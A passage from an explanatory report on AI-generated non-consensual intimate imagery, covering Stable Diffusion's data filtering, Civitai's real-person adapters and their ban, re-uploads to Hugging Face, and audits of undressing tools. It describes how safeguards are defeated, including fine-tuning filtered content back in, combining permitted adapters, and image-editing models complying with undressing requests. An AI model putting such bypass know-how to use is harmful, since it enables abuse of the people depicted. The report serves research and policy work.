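Stability AI trained both versions on parts of LAION-5B, LAION's collection of billions of captioned web images. Before training version 2, it removed adult content with a detector also made by LAION, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, gave child protection as the reason. He argued that an open model should not contain both children and sexual content, as quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. An image generator can combine things it has only seen separately, so removing only illegal images would not have been enough.

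Some users accused the company of censorship. Mostaque replied that they could fine-tune sexual content back in, and that adding content to a model is much easier than taking it out. Stability AI's documentation for a later release says that filtering the data only "partially" mitigates the problem.

The company also replaced the text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers that guide the drawing. Version 1 used an encoder from OpenAI, trained on many pictures of celebrities and works by well-known artists. Version 2 used one from LAION, trained on far fewer. Fortune (2022) likewise reported that the cleaned data made sexual content harder to produce, while the new encoder caused the other losses, such as imitations of particular artists. Both changes would have hindered a user who wanted a sexual image of a film star.

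The filter also removed many harmless pictures of people. Two weeks after the release, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) announced version 2.1, fine-tuned on less aggressively filtered data because users were having trouble generating people. The company said the new filter still removed adult content.

### 37,075 models against 186

Three years later, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for models built on each version and for images tagged as sexual. The row for other models in this table is calculated from their counts and ratios.

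| On Civitai | Version 1.x | Version 2.x | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models for sexual content | 37,075 | 186 | 199 times |
| Other models | about 75,700 | about 930 | 81 times |
| Sexual-content models per other model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 2.45 times |
| Search hits for sexual images | 179,345 or more | 128 | at least 1,401 times |

Kamachee and colleagues call version 2 a notable success for data filtering. Version 1 has 199 times as many sexual-content derivatives as version 2, but it also has 81 times as many derivatives overall. The remaining factor of 2.45 reflects a lower proportion of sexual-content models among version 2's derivatives. At version 1's proportion, there would have been about 460 of them, and there were 186. Their share of the total fell from about a third to about a sixth, which is a real difference but much smaller than the gap in raw counts.

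The image counts are harder to adjust, because Kamachee and colleagues give no matching figure for ordinary images. Dividing 1,401 by the 81-fold gap in other models leaves a factor of about 17. That figure is uncertain, since a popular model may attract more images per derivative as well as more derivatives. The totals also combine several searches, so some images may count more than once, and one search for version 1 exceeded the 100,000 results that Civitai displays.

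The filter may also have made version 2 unpopular. A Reddit user quoted by Kamachee and colleagues wrote that people abandoned it "because it can not generate any NSFW content". If that was the main reason, the filter also caused some of the 81-fold gap. Another user complained about celebrities and artists as well, which suggests that the new encoder contributed. Version 1 also had a three-month head start, and since an adapter works only with a compatible base model, each adapter made for version 1 gave people a reason to stay with it. The counts aren't enough to determine how much of the gap each cause explains. The filter's effect could be much larger than 2.45, or smaller if the new encoder put off makers of sexual content more than other users.

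The counts also cannot show whether people made fewer sexual images overall, because version 1 remained available and anyone who found version 2 useless for the purpose could keep using it. The outcome might have been different if Stability AI had filtered the training data for the first release in August, but comparing the two versions cannot confirm this.

The link to NCII is also indirect. Kamachee and colleagues did not search for NCII itself, for legal and ethical reasons, and assumed that a model's use for sexual content in general is a reasonable guide to its use for NCII. They collected their data in November 2025, six months after Civitai banned models of real people, so the counts probably leave out many of the models most closely connected with NCII. The counts also combine versions 2.0 and 2.1, which had different filters.

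OpenAI had made a better-controlled comparison in 2022 with GLIDE, an earlier image generator. It trained two models with identical settings, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. The model trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit or violent content when asked for it, and neither popularity nor a new encoder can explain that difference. But OpenAI did not quantify the reduction or report any attempt to fine-tune the content back in. It had set its filters to remove too much rather than too little because a developer can easily teach a model more later, but users can do the same with a model they have downloaded.

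### What else was in LAION-5B

An adult-content filter can reduce what a model learns from its training data without revealing what the data contained. LAION introduced the LAION-5B dataset in March 2022. In December 2023, after Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, the researcher David Thiel reported that LAION-5B contained child sexual abuse material. LAION released a cleaned version of the dataset in August 2024, two years after Stable Diffusion 1 came out.

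The cleaned collection helps only developers who train new models. It does not change the weights of older ones, and Kamachee and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion models trained on the original data are still in common use. In FMEA terms, the failure was also very hard to detect, since it took 21 months for someone to report it even though the collection was public. Outsiders cannot inspect a private dataset at all.

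Researchers have also found pornography, NCII or known abuse material in general-purpose datasets besides LAION-5B, including ImageNet and the smaller LAION-400M (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*).

### Tests with a harmless stand-in

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering under controlled conditions in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They removed pictures of children from the training data, trained image generators from scratch on the rest, and measured how hard it was to get a picture of a child wearing glasses, which they used as a harmless stand-in for legal and ethical reasons. Human raters judged the results.

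The filtering was incomplete from the start. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automatic methods for detecting children in captioned images. The best found 94% of the images that showed children, so it would miss millions in a collection the size of LAION-5B.

To measure difficulty, they asked how long an attacker would need. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability r. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

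1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Let Q be the smallest n that brings this chance up to a chosen level, such as 95%. The total time is t₁ + t₂ × Q, where t₁ is the time to modify the model and t₂ is the time to make and check one image. For example, if one attempt in a thousand succeeds, Q is about 3,000. At five seconds each, 3,000 attempts take a little over four hours on a home computer. A hosted service would probably ban an account long before its 3,000th suspicious request, so the same model is considerably safer on a server.

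The filtered models in the experiment were much weaker than that. An attacker using only prompts needed at most 12 attempts to have a high chance of getting the stand-in image, although the pictures differed somewhat from those of an unfiltered model. After the filtered models were fine-tuned on ordinary pictures of children, an attacker needed about as many attempts as with an unfiltered model. Fine-tuning could even add the concept to models whose training data had contained none of it. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering methods give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight models.

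They argue that a defence for an open-weight model should make t₁ comparable to the time needed to train a model from scratch. Training Stable Diffusion 1 took 150,000 hours of processor time, according to its model card, whereas efficient fine-tuning typically takes less than an hour on a small graphics processor. Some researchers are trying to narrow this gap by making a removed ability harder to relearn. Kamachee and colleagues cite one method for image models that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content.

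Creţu and colleagues' experiment doesn't directly test Stability AI's filter, because they removed images of children from the training data, while Stability AI removed adult content. They chose children partly because "sexually explicit" is harder to define. But they report that other researchers have got sexually explicit images out of version 2 models, and the 186 sexual-content models on Civitai suggest that users trained version 2 to produce what the filter had left out.

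The two research teams reach very different conclusions about filtering, partly because they measured different things. Creţu and colleagues measured what a determined person can do with the weights, while Kamachee and colleagues counted what many people did. A barrier that takes an hour to overcome can still deter a casual user. Kamachee and colleagues compare filtering to measures against digital piracy, where removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14% although determined users could still find the files. They add that many of the people who make NCII are minors. The piracy comparison is weaker once somebody has fine-tuned the content back in and shared the resulting model. The quality of the filter also matters. The developers of the video model Wan 2.1 reported filtering their data, but the model still became popular for sexual content.

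Stricter filtering of training data does more harm to a model's ordinary uses. OpenAI removed about 5% of DALL-E 2's training data, most of it harmless, and found that the word "woman" appeared 14% less often in the captions and "man" 6% less often. It largely corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight. Creţu and colleagues' filtered models had trouble generating playgrounds. In the most drastic case they discuss, developers removed every picture of a person from the training data and then could not get the model to generate any images of people, harmful or benign. This was enough to protect against harmful prompts, but the model would have been of little use to the filmmaker in Rismani and colleagues' analysis.

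## Civitai and the sharing of add-on models of real people

Kamachee and colleagues took their counts from Civitai, the most active site for sharing image generators that users have fine-tuned. It opened in November 2022, three months after Stability AI published Stable Diffusion 1. Until May 2025 its users could also upload adapters that made a generator draw a particular real person, and by the end of 2024 the site offered more than 30,000 of these adapters. Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, but anyone could download an adapter and use it on their own computer, where Civitai could not enforce the rule.

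### One upload, many users

Once someone uploads an adapter to a hosting platform, others can use it without training their own. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes why Civitai became a popular place to share adapters. Hugging Face offered many of the same base models, but Civitai displayed large sample pictures beside each one, so visitors could see what kind of images each model produced. They could also rate models, comment on them and follow a link to a service that would run them. By late 2023 the site had an estimated 25 to 30 million visits a month and fewer than ten reported employees.

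Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to moderate than ordinary posts because they are both content and tools. A moderator can look at a photograph and decide whether it breaks the rules, but an adapter's harmful outputs may not exist yet when the moderator reviews it. Any that users generate later will be on their own computers, where the moderator can't see them.

Making an adapter of a real person takes minutes on consumer hardware, and most Civitai users don't have to make one because they can download one that someone else uploaded. By the end of 2024, about 2,800 people had uploaded models of celebrities to the site, and users had downloaded those models nearly 15 million times, or roughly 5,300 times per uploader.

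### Almost 35,000 models of identifiable people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a three-part study, first examined the public records of every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged as depicting a celebrity. These 34,439 models had been downloaded 14,908,183 times since the site opened, and 80% of them were LoRA adapters. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a newer open-weight image generator, and rose to almost 2,400 in December.

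For the second part, Hawkins and colleagues examined 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out those that few people had downloaded. They judged from each model's name and description whether it was meant to depict an identifiable person.

| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Versions examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Models of identifiable people | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
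| Of these, on Civitai | 799 | 1,085 |
| Of these, on Hugging Face | 11 | 186 |

In December 2024, 44.3% of the Flux adapters that users uploaded to Civitai depicted identifiable people. This high share supports the researchers' view that the release of Flux contributed to the jump in August.

About 96% of the models of real people in this hand-labelled set depicted women. On Civitai, users had downloaded the models of women 1.46 million times and those of men about 24,000 times, an even greater imbalance.

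The most popular models mostly depicted famous people. Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models, 46 depicted people who work in film and television, 25 musicians, 14 performers in pornography and 13 internet personalities. But the celebrity tag also covered much less famous people. More than 1,000 models had tags connecting the person with Instagram, and one of those people had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Wagner and Cetinic point out in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) that many such people may be unable to pay to have fake sexual images taken down.

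A few uploaders supplied a large share of the models. One account had uploaded 975, nearly 3% of the total. About half of the uploaders had contributed one model each, and these made up only 4% of the total. Hawkins and colleagues therefore suggest banning the most active uploaders as well as deleting their files. This would at least slow the supply of new models.

### Downloads are not images

Nobody can work out the number of victims or images from the 15 million downloads, because a person may download hundreds of adapters and never use most of them, or download just one and make thousands of pictures. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they could not measure how realistic or sexual the results would be.

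The tags are also weak evidence of how people use the models. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models as "sexy", but only 77 models as nude and 46 as not safe for work. A tag shows how the uploader advertised the model. People may use a model without any such tag to make NCII, or use a "sexy" one for clothed portraits. Uploaders also had a reason to avoid explicit tags, because Civitai's rules prohibited sexual depictions of real people. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that some uploaders disguised what their models were for. If they are right, the low counts for explicit tags understate the problem.

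Public records also omit models that people keep to themselves or share in private groups. The total may therefore be far higher than 35,000, though some of the tagged models may not depict real people.

Some of the missing evidence of use comes from 404 Media, a technology news site, which reported seeing non-consensual sexual images, both on Civitai and elsewhere, that people had made with models from the platform. This establishes that people used the models this way, but not how often.

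### What else people made and shared

Wagner and Cetinic collected records of 40.6 million images and 231,252 models from across the platform. They found Civitai's separate marker for models of real people on 33,804 adapters, about 15% of the adapters on the site. This is close to the 34,439 models that Hawkins and colleagues found through uploaders' tags. The agreement makes a large error in either count less likely, although both would miss a model whose uploader concealed that it depicted a real person.

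Wagner and Cetinic gave the adapters' names and tags to three language models to identify the people depicted. They kept an answer only if at least two models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. This left 8,243 different people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, and pornography performers were the second largest among women. The method can only recognise people with a public record, so the count would have excluded adapters of private individuals, such as a neighbour or former partner.

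The share of sexual or otherwise mature images on the site also rose, from 41% of those posted in January 2023 to 80% by the end of December 2024. Civitai's ratings are a rough measure, since even the second-mildest level covers revealing clothing and some violence. Wagner and Cetinic also warn that automatic classifiers wrongly label images of women as explicit more often than images of men. A constant bias of that kind would raise both percentages but would not by itself explain why the share nearly doubled.

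Most of these images were not NCII, since the site prohibited users from posting sexual images of real people. Wagner and Cetinic see the rise as part of a feedback loop in which tips, votes and popular tags reward sexual content and encourage people to make more of it. Their figures fit that explanation, but also a simpler one, that people who wanted such content heard about the site and joined.

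### Paying someone else to make the model

In late 2023 Civitai introduced "bounties", which let users offer others a reward for making a model or image. The reward was in Buzz, the site's currency, which users could buy with real money. Most early requests for models or images of real people concerned celebrities and influencers, but 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* describes at least one involving a private person with no significant online presence.

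*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) analysed 4,847 of these requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025. About 62% were for a LoRA adapter, which the requester and possibly others could reuse, and 30% were for an image. The average reward was $6.00 for sexual or otherwise mature requests and $5.30 for the rest, although some requesters discussed further payments that are not in the records.

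Mature requests made up 48% of the total. Their weekly share rose steadily, passed half by September 2024 and continued to grow.

Ghosh and colleagues confirmed 323 requests for models or images of real people, of which 289 concerned women and 31 concerned men. Only 24 of the 323 were openly mature, but a requester who receives an ordinary adapter of a real person can still use it to make sexual images. The figure of 24 may also be too low, because the language model the researchers used to find requests for real people refused to process the most explicit pictures. For requests that Civitai had rated as mature, they could give it only the titles and descriptions, so it would have missed a person who appeared only in the sample images.

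Civitai displayed a notice on some requests for models of real people. The notice said the site allowed only work-safe images for non-commercial use, and it gave the person depicted a way to ask for the request's removal. Ghosh and colleagues found it on 85.6% of the requests that were not openly mature but on only 58.3% of those that were, where it mattered most. The second percentage is imprecise because it is based on just 24 requests. Civitai did not explain how it decided where to put the notice. If it relied partly on requesters to declare that they wanted a model of a real person, those who planned to break the rules had a good reason not to.

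In August 2024 Civitai banned requests for real people altogether, but Ghosh and colleagues found that they continued.

Consent was just as hard to check. In three cases the requester claimed to be the person in the pictures. In a fourth, other users questioned the ethics of the request, and the requester replied that the pictures showed their wife. Civitai had no procedure for the wife to confirm this.

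### Two permitted files and one harmful combination

Before the ban, Civitai's users could upload an adapter that reproduced a real person's face and body, or one that made a generator draw a particular sexual act. Both complied with the rules as long as nobody posted sexual images of a real person on the site. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Maiberg (2025), a reporter for 404 Media, describes spending time in online groups devoted to NCII and seeing how easily members downloaded the two kinds of model, combined them and posted the results elsewhere.

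An analyst who examines one adapter at a time can miss the hazard of combining them. One adapter draws clothed portraits of an actress, and another draws sexual images of people who do not exist. A failure modes and effects analysis would list how each might fail, such as by producing a poor likeness or distorted hands. But when both work as their makers intended, using them together produces non-consensual intimate images of the actress. Similarly, the Mars Polar Lander was lost although no component had broken.

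Testing combinations of adapters would not help much either. If a platform hosts 1,000 adapters of real people and 1,000 for sexual content, its moderators have 2,000 files to check but a million possible pairs, though some pairs would not work because both adapters need a compatible base model. The moderators could predict the result of almost any pair without running it, but the platform cannot refuse a pair because the user chooses it after downloading the files.

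Banning sexual adapters would not be enough either. Wagner and Cetinic took the ten most downloaded complete models on Civitai and prompted each for a picture of a woman and a picture of a man, without mentioning clothes. Most of the women were nude, while the men often wore professional clothing. The test was small and used the same random starting point for each model, but it suggests that many popular base models can draw nudity without a separate sexual adapter. Some adapters of real people also introduced sexual content themselves. Hawkins and colleagues quote an uploader who warned that an adapter of a pornographic performer tended to produce explicit pictures because of its training images.

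An STPA is more likely to expose the problem, because the analyst has to state the conditions that make an action unsafe. A platform acts unsafely when it distributes an adapter of a real person who has not consented, and the people who download it have a generator that can draw sexual images. The second condition has been true since the release of Stable Diffusion 1, so a platform needs to check only whether the person has consented.

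A platform has more control if it runs the generator itself, because the base model, the adapters and the prompt all arrive in a single request. Civitai also offered image generation on its site. According to 404 Media, OctoML generated the images from prompts that Civitai's users typed, and reporters could see prompts in which users tried to produce NCII. In November 2023 Civitai extended its content rules to every image generated on the site. Some users responded by moving their work offline. Gorwa and Veale quote one who had spent an hour downloading all the celebrity models they liked in case Civitai removed them.

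### What a check on each upload can miss

Civitai had almost no moderation when it opened. Its staff admitted that they had copied their terms of service from a standard hosting agreement and that none of them were lawyers. In mid-2023, after complaints from users, the company published detailed rules. The rules prohibited any "mature or suggestive" portrayal of a real person and held clothing to the standard of a "conservative high school dress code". Software checked every uploaded image for mature content.

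These rules applied to the pictures on the site, so, as Hawkins and colleagues note, an uploader could comply by choosing inoffensive sample images, regardless of what the model could do once downloaded. Hugging Face had a stricter policy, which prohibited publishing content without the explicit consent of the people it represented. But Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 models of real people there, and none of the model descriptions they examined mentioned consent. The stricter policy made little difference to these models because Hugging Face seemed to rely on users to report violations.

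Civitai also depended on uploaders to say what a model represented. Gorwa and Veale report that human moderators reviewed new images from a model if its uploader had marked it as depicting a real person. An uploader who wanted to avoid this review could leave the model unmarked or give it a coded name. Moderators could perhaps recognise a film star's face in the sample images, but if the images showed a private person, they would have no way to tell whether she was real or invented.

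Checks on individual uploads work better when a file's sole purpose is prohibited. Hawkins and colleagues cite a progress report in which Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and was removing five to ten models a month. They take this as evidence that proactive enforcement can work. The figures exclude any models Civitai missed, although Hawkins and colleagues found none designed to produce photorealistic minors among those they studied. An adapter of an adult's face is a harder case because it also has harmless uses, such as satire and fan art.

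Hawkins and colleagues suggest that platforms require evidence of consent before they host any model of a real person. Moderators could then judge each file without guessing what users might combine it with. They would still have to recognise real people whom uploaders passed off as fictional, and verify claims such as the one about the requester's wife.

Some users keep a model even after moderators remove it. In April 2024 Civitai made this easier by introducing private storage, which it advertised as a way to keep access to models after they were deleted from the site.

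### The ban of May 2025

Payment companies forced Civitai to change its rules in early May 2025. The site banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped creators from earning money with content depicting real people, and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The company that handled Civitai's card payments was not satisfied and withdrew. From 23 May, users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

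On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image depicting a real person. The ban covered private individuals as well as celebrities, and clothed portraits as well as sexual images. It also covered fan art of film characters that resembled the actors who played them.

Civitai gave new laws as one reason for the change. President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act that week. Maiberg explains that the act makes non-consensual sexual images a crime, including those made with AI, and holds platforms liable for them. Civitai also mentioned the deepfake provisions in the European Union's AI Act. But it described the change as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish within the week. The immediate deadline therefore came from the payment companies, though the new laws may have influenced those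 companies too. A competing site, Tensor.Art, later restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

Payment companies therefore belong in the control diagram, along with users, modifiers and hosting platforms. They can cut off a platform's income, though they can't inspect or delete an adapter. Cutting off income is a powerful but imprecise control, since the loss of card payments also affected Civitai customers who had never downloaded a model of a real person.

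The ban dealt with the combination of adapters by prohibiting one of the two kinds. Moderators no longer had to consider how someone might use a likeness, only whether an upload depicted a real person. The ban also stopped people from sharing models of themselves. Civitai said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, which might allow some of these models to return.

Maiberg thought the ban would seriously hamper people who made NCII, at least for a time, and quoted a prolific creator who complained that it had affected them. But Civitai did not explain how it would recognise models of people who were not famous, and Maiberg noted that automated systems could not detect them. The original uploaders still had their files, and 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face.

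## Where the models went after Civitai banned them

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after it changed its rules in May 2025, according to 404 Media. If removing models from a platform works as a barrier, the deleted models should have become harder to get, and people should have made less NCII with them. Researchers and reporters have since tracked many of the deleted files, but they know much less about the images made with them or the people depicted in those images.

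### Copies on Hugging Face

People began copying models to other sites before the ban. Civitai had tightened its content rules a month earlier, on 23 April 2025. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) catalogued 23,947 image models, across eight platforms, that their makers advertised for purposes the platforms' rules prohibit or restrict. Almost half of the catalogued models dated April 2025 appeared on one day, 24 April, on a site that archives models from elsewhere.

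The models' makers may not have left Civitai, although Wang and colleagues call this a migration. The makers added nearly as many such models to Civitai in May (446) as in April (451). Every model on the archive is a copy from another platform, so a single automated import could have produced the spike. Only 935 of the 23,947 models advertised a real person's likeness.

The effort to save the models of real people was more deliberate. Hundreds of users joined a chat group whose members tracked down deleted models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, partly with automated software. In July 2025, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them there by checking Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models. That is about a tenth of the 50,000, and a minimum, because the reporter could find only the copies the group had indexed.

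The copies had generic names, so someone who searched Hugging Face for an actress would not find the model of her. The ban made the models harder to find by chance, but did little to stop people who knew to look them up in the group's separate index.

A fairly small number of people stored the files. Wang and colleagues followed the archive's links to 3,820 files on Hugging Face, which came from 424 accounts. Hawkins and colleagues had suggested that Civitai ban its most active uploaders, and the same measure could have removed much of this archive.

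Hugging Face was slow to act. It did not reply to 404 Media, and the models were still up more than a week later, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. The company's head of communications asked people to report such content. Transformer sent links to the models it had reviewed, and by 24 July the company had removed some but left others up, and it did not ban the main uploaders. One model had been online for almost five months, since before Civitai's ban, so not every model there came from the rescue effort.

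Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content made without consent but do not explicitly prohibit models of real people, so its moderators had to judge how people would use each likeness. Many cases were easy to judge. Transformer found dozens of models of female celebrities with explicit file names. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described similar piecemeal enforcement in November 2026, when the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks and left many others up.

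### Two studies of an anonymous forum

Some of the sharing took place on 4chan, a forum where most people post without a name. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) collected 282,154 comments posted from 9 June to 21 November 2025 in a long-running 4chan community devoted to making NCII. They labelled a sample by hand and the rest with software. About 12% of the comments mentioned a resource, such as a model, an adapter, a guide or a file-sharing service.

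These mentions spiked in July and August, about two months after Civitai's ban, and 75% of the requests for resources were for tools that let people make images themselves. We would expect this if Civitai's former users had come to 4chan for adapters. But the data begin 18 days after the ban, so the spike can't be compared with activity before it, and Medeiros and colleagues call it only "possible displacement". A popular new model could also have caused the spike.

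One comment from July suggests that the ban both displaced adapter-making and inconvenienced users. The user said that people had been forced to make new adapters privately since the ban, and could not find adapters for two particular celebrities.

Asking someone else for an image seldom worked. The software found 62 answers to 17,702 requests, or 0.4%, though it probably missed some. People who got no answer had a reason to learn to make images themselves, and some did. Among the few users who posted under a name, 71 began posting their own images during the study, and 40 of them had previously exchanged messages with someone who gave instructions or shared tools.

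In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a different 4chan board, where users post photographs and ask others to alter them. They collected 3,661 threads with 80,366 posts from 27 January to 8 March 2026. They also traced the models on one archive and found that 99.6% had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. Those platforms had deleted 63.0% of the models at least once, yet people could still download them.

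So deletion often fails to make a model unavailable. The 63.0% doesn't measure how often, though, because it is a share of the models in the archive, and an archive naturally collects what other sites delete. Suppose the archive has 1,000 models, of which the platforms have deleted 630. The share is 63% whether the platforms deleted 700 models in total or 7,000, but 90% of the deleted models would have survived in the first case and only 9% in the second. Wang and colleagues found that 12% of harmful models remained available after a platform banned them. Their figure is probably lower because they counted all kinds of harmful models, including many that depict no real person and that some platforms allow.

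Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 sexual images and videos on the board and judged that 55.8% depicted people who were not celebrities. An earlier study of a dedicated deepfake site had found 4.7%, but some of the difference arises because that site accepted only celebrities. The new figure also depends on an AI classifier that was right about 88 of 100 test images. Even so, a large share of the targets were people whose likenesses probably had no ready-made adapter. Someone who wants a sexual image of a classmate has to train an adapter or use a tool that can alter a single photograph, and Civitai's ban on likenesses affects neither.

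### Image-editing tools that run on Hugging Face

Hugging Face offers many tools of the second kind. Besides storing models, it hosts "Spaces", small applications that let visitors run a model in a web browser. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, audited them for AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms. In June 2026 they gathered the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Of these, only 3% checked the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture.

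The researchers then tested the models behind the nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and asked it in plain words to undress the person. Seven did so. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). But their safeguards also have gaps. Ding and colleagues cite reporting that people have used both to edit photographs of women so that they appear in bikinis.

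Bouchaud and Semenzin published their own image-editing Spaces to find out what visitors wanted. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved someone recognisable, which fits Cui and colleagues' finding that many targets are not famous.

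Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a minimum because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. It could also be too high, because people who get an error may reword the request and try again, and people refused by other services may be especially likely to try an unfamiliar tool. It is also unclear how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people. Still, the experiment establishes that people look for NCII on general-purpose editing tools, so a Space's innocent description is not evidence that its users are harmless.

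These Spaces run on Hugging Face's computers, so a visitor cannot delete a filter from one, as a user can with a downloaded model. A Space can have the same safeguards as any model hosted by a company, but most of these Spaces lacked them. The illustrative FMEA scored a missing output filter on a company's own servers at only 54, on the assumption that the company had one and would rarely lose it. If 97% of the tools have no such filter, occurrence rises from 2 to 10 and the score becomes 9 × 10 × 3 = 270. Unlike the 900 for downloaded copies, this score can come down, because whoever controls the Space can add the filter.

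Responsibility for doing so is divided among the person who publishes the model, the person who builds a Space around it, and Hugging Face, which runs the result. In a letter of 30 July 2026, Senator Margaret Hassan of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked the company to explain who was supposed to prevent misuse. According to the letter, Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards used by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It had also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Children referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator and a police reporting service.

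The company's technical objection is partly valid, because Spaces contain whatever code their makers write. But Hugging Face could test the tools without filtering every request. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes a prototype that did this in August 2026 and automatically found several Spaces that can undress the person in a picture. Such a check needs to establish that the output is sexual and that the face still matches the original, since an explicit picture of an invented person is not NCII.

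The prototype could test most but not all of the 55 image-editing Spaces then most in demand, because 83% used a common framework that generally lets a program operate them. It also depends on a somewhat arbitrary threshold for how similar two faces must be, and it misses tools that draw celebrities without needing a photograph. It would still give Hugging Face feedback that the company otherwise gets mainly from complaints. Hugging Face could then require a filter on the tools that fail the test, or close them.

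### Displacement and friction

The survival of so many files does not show whether Civitai's ban protected anyone. Even if an archive preserves every deleted model, far fewer people may use them, because some never hear of the archive and others give up looking. Most of the files could also disappear without reducing the harm, if the ones people want remain.

The most careful study of displacement concerns two other events in the same weeks. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, and a week later one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes closed after a service provider withdrew. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined whether activity on three other sites then fell. They counted weekly posts in sections for sexual fakes and for ordinary pornography from November 2024 to September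 2025.

For each section of interest, they found the weighted average of ordinary sections that best matched its activity before the events. They then used the same average after the events to predict what would have happened without them. As a check, they repeated the calculation for the ordinary sections, as if the events had targeted them, and ranked the results. A real effect should rank first or close to it.

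| Section and measure | Average weekly difference from prediction | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes: posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Site A, fakes: newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Site B, AI-generated: posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, AI-generated: newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Site B, fakes: posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, celebrities: posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
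| 4chan, requests: posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Five of the seven measures rose clearly above the prediction, and none fell clearly below it. The 4chan result is weaker evidence than it appears, because it ranked first of ten, which would happen by chance one time in ten. But the posts there were closely related to NCII. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86.1% asked for sexual fakes, mostly of private individuals such as partners, colleagues and classmates.

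Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved to other sites, but movement alone can hardly explain the whole increase. The closed site had gathered 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, while Site A alone gained 737 a week. Site A's increase also began in March, before the law or the closure. Improvements in image and video generators during 2025 may also have contributed. They would have increased posts of AI-made fakes without affecting the ordinary sections, so the method would have attributed that increase to the law and the closure. Civitai's ban fell in the same period, and the method cannot separate its effect from the others.

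The study is good evidence that the law and the closure did not quickly reduce posting on these three sites. It does not measure harm, since one post may contain images of several people and many images are never posted. To show that Civitai's ban protected people, researchers would need to know how many people appeared in such images before and after it, preferably with a comparison group the ban did not affect. They could repeat a large survey every year, although victims who do not know about the images could not report them. Counts of helpline calls and image removal requests would also help, but these may rise because a new law encourages victims to come forward.

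Nobody appears to have such data for the ban. Even reliable download counts would be useful. Wang and colleagues report an average of 23,023 downloads for harmful models on the archive, compared with 1,549 on Civitai. But the archive copies its listings from other platforms and may have copied their download counts too, so the higher average is weak evidence that people use the archive more.

Removing a model from a platform probably reduces f, the share of harmful requests that go to unfiltered copies, because some casual users stop at the first obstacle. No study yet shows whether the reduction is closer to 5% or 50%, so an analyst who wants to rely on a takedown should check that the rest of the safety argument still holds if f does not fall at all.

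### Barriers elsewhere

Removing models is one of many possible interventions. Ding and colleagues used more than a hundred sources to map the technologies involved in AI-generated NCII, and sorted the technologies into 11 categories with five roles. The last column here adds examples of barriers.

| Role | Technologies | Possible barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, models, interfaces | Filter the data; check pictures before the user sees them |
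| Distribution | Channels where people post the images | Remove reported images and block new copies |
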